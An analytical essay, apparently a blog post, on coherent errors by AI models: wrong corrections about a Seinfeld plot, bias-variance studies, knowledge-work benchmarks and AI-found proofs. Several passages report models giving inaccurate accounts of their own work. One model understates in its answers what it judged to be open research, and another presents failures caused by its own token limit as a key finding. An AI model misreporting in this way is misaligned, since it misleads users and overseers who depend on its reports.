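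The blogger described this correctly to Claude Opus 4.8, in a message full of typos. The model replied that the character was George, gave George a police-officer girlfriend called Gwen, and had Jerry deliver George's line. The changes fit together, because if George takes the test, someone else has to give the advice. The wrong version is also more typical, because George usually lies.

Opus 5 came out just before the author published, so the author reran the question on it within a day. The model had no web access, and each condition with the author's message used 30 fresh conversations. The author later added two smaller Claude models, with 36 conversations per condition. The first column below gives results for a plain question about who takes the test. The other columns show how often the model told a user who was right that they were wrong.

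| Model | Plain question, wrong answer | Message with typos | With typos and the Claude app's instructions | Typos removed, with the app's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0 of 80 | 63% | 47% | 17% |
| Opus 5 | 7 of 90 | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 36 of 36 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5 of 36 | 14% | 0% | 22% |

The drop from 63% to 7% is far too large to be chance, even with 30 samples. But Opus 5 did slightly worse on the plain question, mostly at its lowest thinking setting. Its wrong corrections were rarer but just as coherent, and they repeated the same story as before, with George in the chair, an invented girlfriend and the advice coming from Jerry.

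The Sonnet models showed the opposite trend. Sonnet 5 wrongly corrected the user more often than Sonnet 4.6 did, even though it usually answered the plain question correctly. Sonnet 4.6 never answered the plain question correctly, so when it accepted the user's correct version, it was probably just agreeing.

All of these results come from one question about one episode. The author wrote the question, systematically tested only Anthropic's models, and had Claude models read and grade most of the responses, with spot checks. An earlier grading rule, which counted the first character named in a response as its answer, had produced about ten false findings. The author published the transcripts and retractions, which makes the numbers easier to trust, but they are good evidence only about this mistake and weak evidence about others. Opus 4.8 made no wrong corrections on five better-known facts,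 even with typos and muddled wording.

### Whether the remaining errors repeat

As models get larger, the errors that vary between samples become rarer, while those that a model repeats every time stay about as common, as Tan and colleagues found. A study from Anthropic's fellowship programme seems to point the other way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that does something different each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

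$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

The measure has an odd property, which is easiest to see in the squared-error version, one of three that they tried. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer, and the model gives it with probability $q$. Write the right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), so that the model's average answer is $(1-q, q)$. Then

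$$\text{bias}^2 = 2q^2, \qquad \text{variance} = 2q(1-q), \qquad \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}} = 1-q$$

A model that gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and the right answer otherwise, has an incoherence score of 0.4. If it improves and gives that wrong answer only 10% of the time, its score rises to 0.9. Its errors are all still the same, but they count as more incoherent because the score includes variation between right and wrong answers. So the score doesn't simply reflect the share of errors that a model repeats.

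Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of model size by giving general-knowledge questions to Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They ranked questions as harder when the largest model's reasoning was longer. On easy questions, error incoherence fell as the models grew, so a larger share of the remaining error was systematic. This agrees with Tan and colleagues. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy.

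The clearest result was that, in every setting, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But even on the same question, answers from longer attempts varied more than those from shorter ones, and were about equally accurate.

Althoubi's finding that switching reasoning on made wrong answers more alike does not necessarily contradict Hägele and colleagues' results, because the two studies made different comparisons. Althoubi compared the same model with reasoning on and off, and looked only at how similar the wrong answers were. Hägele and colleagues mostly compared attempts that happened to run long with ones that ran short, and they counted right answers as scatter in their score. When they deliberately raised the amount of reasoning, error incoherence fell slightly in every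 model except Claude Sonnet 4.

Critics objected to how the study used the word "coherence". They said an almost perfect model could still score as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors were random. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would score as perfectly coherent. They also said the study's emphasis was selective. Its abstract highlights settings where larger models were more incoherent, but one critic pointed out that the errors of Google's Gemma 3 models became less incoherent with size on four of five groups of questions.

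One of the researchers conceded that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The researcher also said the team hadn't studied whether the mistakes within a single answer go together. Another apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

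The critics were mostly right about size. Two of the three settings that supported the stronger claim were a survey of people's opinions about which beings and organisations are coherent, and a set of small networks trained to imitate a mathematical procedure. The tests on real language models gave mixed results. The finding about length held up much better, and the main critic accepted that the paper could honestly have reported it.

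The concession matters for coherent errors because a model can give a different wrong answer each time, and each one can still be internally consistent. Sonnet 5 sometimes gave the *Melrose Place* story to Elaine and sometimes to Kramer, each time naming a real episode and inventing a plot to match. Hägele and colleagues' score would count that as scatter, but a person who saw only one answer would find it just as convincing. Their study, which used models from 2025, therefore can't show whether newer models' answers are more coherent. It does suggest that asking again should expose a larger share of the errors on long, hard tasks than on easy ones.

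### Errors that take more work to notice

The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* compares the errors stronger and weaker models make on the same 91 tasks. Weaker models miss relevant files or produce unusable results. Stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that emerge only from combining several sources. A missing file is easy to notice, but finding a missed detail may require redoing much of the task. Mollick (2026) had a similar impression after using Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he writes that its weaknesses were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors.

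Some of the shift toward subtle mistakes would happen even if models never learned to make subtler ones, because obvious errors are the easiest to find and fix, so they disappear first. The remaining errors are hard for readers to find, but there aren't necessarily more of them than before.

A model can sometimes identify what is wrong with its own answer. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models about 40 research questions that nobody had yet studied, taken from newly accepted papers. When GPT-6-Astra had to judge whether each question was open, it was right 98% of the time, but in its ordinary answers it plainly stated that the question was open only 8% of the time. It tended to make the questions sound partly studied and to overstate what related papers had shown. Nothing in such an answer would look wrong, and a researcher who trusted it might drop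 a good project.

Zyskind also gave 22 models the same papers. The more capable models judged better, but had a larger gap between what they judged and what their answers plainly stated. A larger gap doesn't prove that their answers were worse than those of weaker models. If a model's judgment improves from 60% to 98% while its answers stay at 8%, the gap grows from 52 points to 90, but the reader is no better or worse off. Astra's figure rose from 8% to 95% when software assembled the answer from the model's separate judgments, so the problem was in writing the answer, not in what the model could work out.

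The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. One of Astra's failures was a coherent error. While running a small experiment on other models, it allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This conclusion fitted the data, but Astra's own token limit had caused the failures.

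Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested in the next round, in November, met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the two rounds were equally hard, Anthropic's model improved a great deal in a month or so, while OpenAI's didn't. Yet the two newer models score about the same on Epoch AI's general index of ability, so that index is a poor guide to this kind of work.

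In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Each of these habits would make a misreading of the request less likely to be corrected. A model that relies on its first attempt doesn't reread the request for another interpretation, and preferring its own work makes it a poor judge of whether it should.

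Models' preference for their own output may be getting worse. Queen and Zou found that this bias, measured when models act as judges, was one of three effects that had grown stronger. As models improve, though, their own answers are more often the better ones, so only cases like Epoch AI's, where the other work was better, clearly show a bias.

Bigger research projects have similar problems. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The agents achieved at most 15% of the published technique's improvement.

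### What the mathematical results show

Models with these habits also solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics in the same year. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily to prove the same result without an outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came out that month.

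OpenAI also released an AI-generated proof about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), multiplying two very large $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^{2.25}$ operations and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

These proofs are strong evidence against the view that models only produce text that sounds right. The matrix result is especially interesting because it contradicts what experts expected. A system that always gave the typical answer would have tried to prove that the exponent was 2, and failed.

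The proofs are much weaker evidence that a model will work out what someone wants. Mathematicians had already stated the problems precisely, so there was little room to misread the task.

A proof checker also makes it possible to ignore failures. As a made-up example, suppose that each of 10,000 agents works alone and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a correct proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is

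$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

On average, ten of the proofs will be correct and 9,990 will be wrong. If a checker can reject the wrong ones, they waste only computing time. Otherwise, somebody would have to find the ten correct proofs among thousands that may look equally convincing. OpenAI's agents didn't work this simply, but the example shows why a published proof is little evidence of how often a model is right when nobody can check its answers automatically.

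This may also explain why models rely on their first attempts in work at Epoch AI but not in mathematics. When a checker rejects a proof, the agent has a reason to try something else. No program could have alerted Astra that it had mistaken its own token limit for a discovery. Success in one kind of work doesn't automatically transfer to another, even when computers can grade both. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 on its software index.

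The best recent models also do well on some tasks where the difficulty is understanding the request, such as following an unusual definition or rejecting an impossible engineering problem. In both cases, the text contains the information the model needs. When a definition is missing, even GPT-6-astra often gets the meaning wrong, so progress in such cases depends on whether the model asks for the definition.
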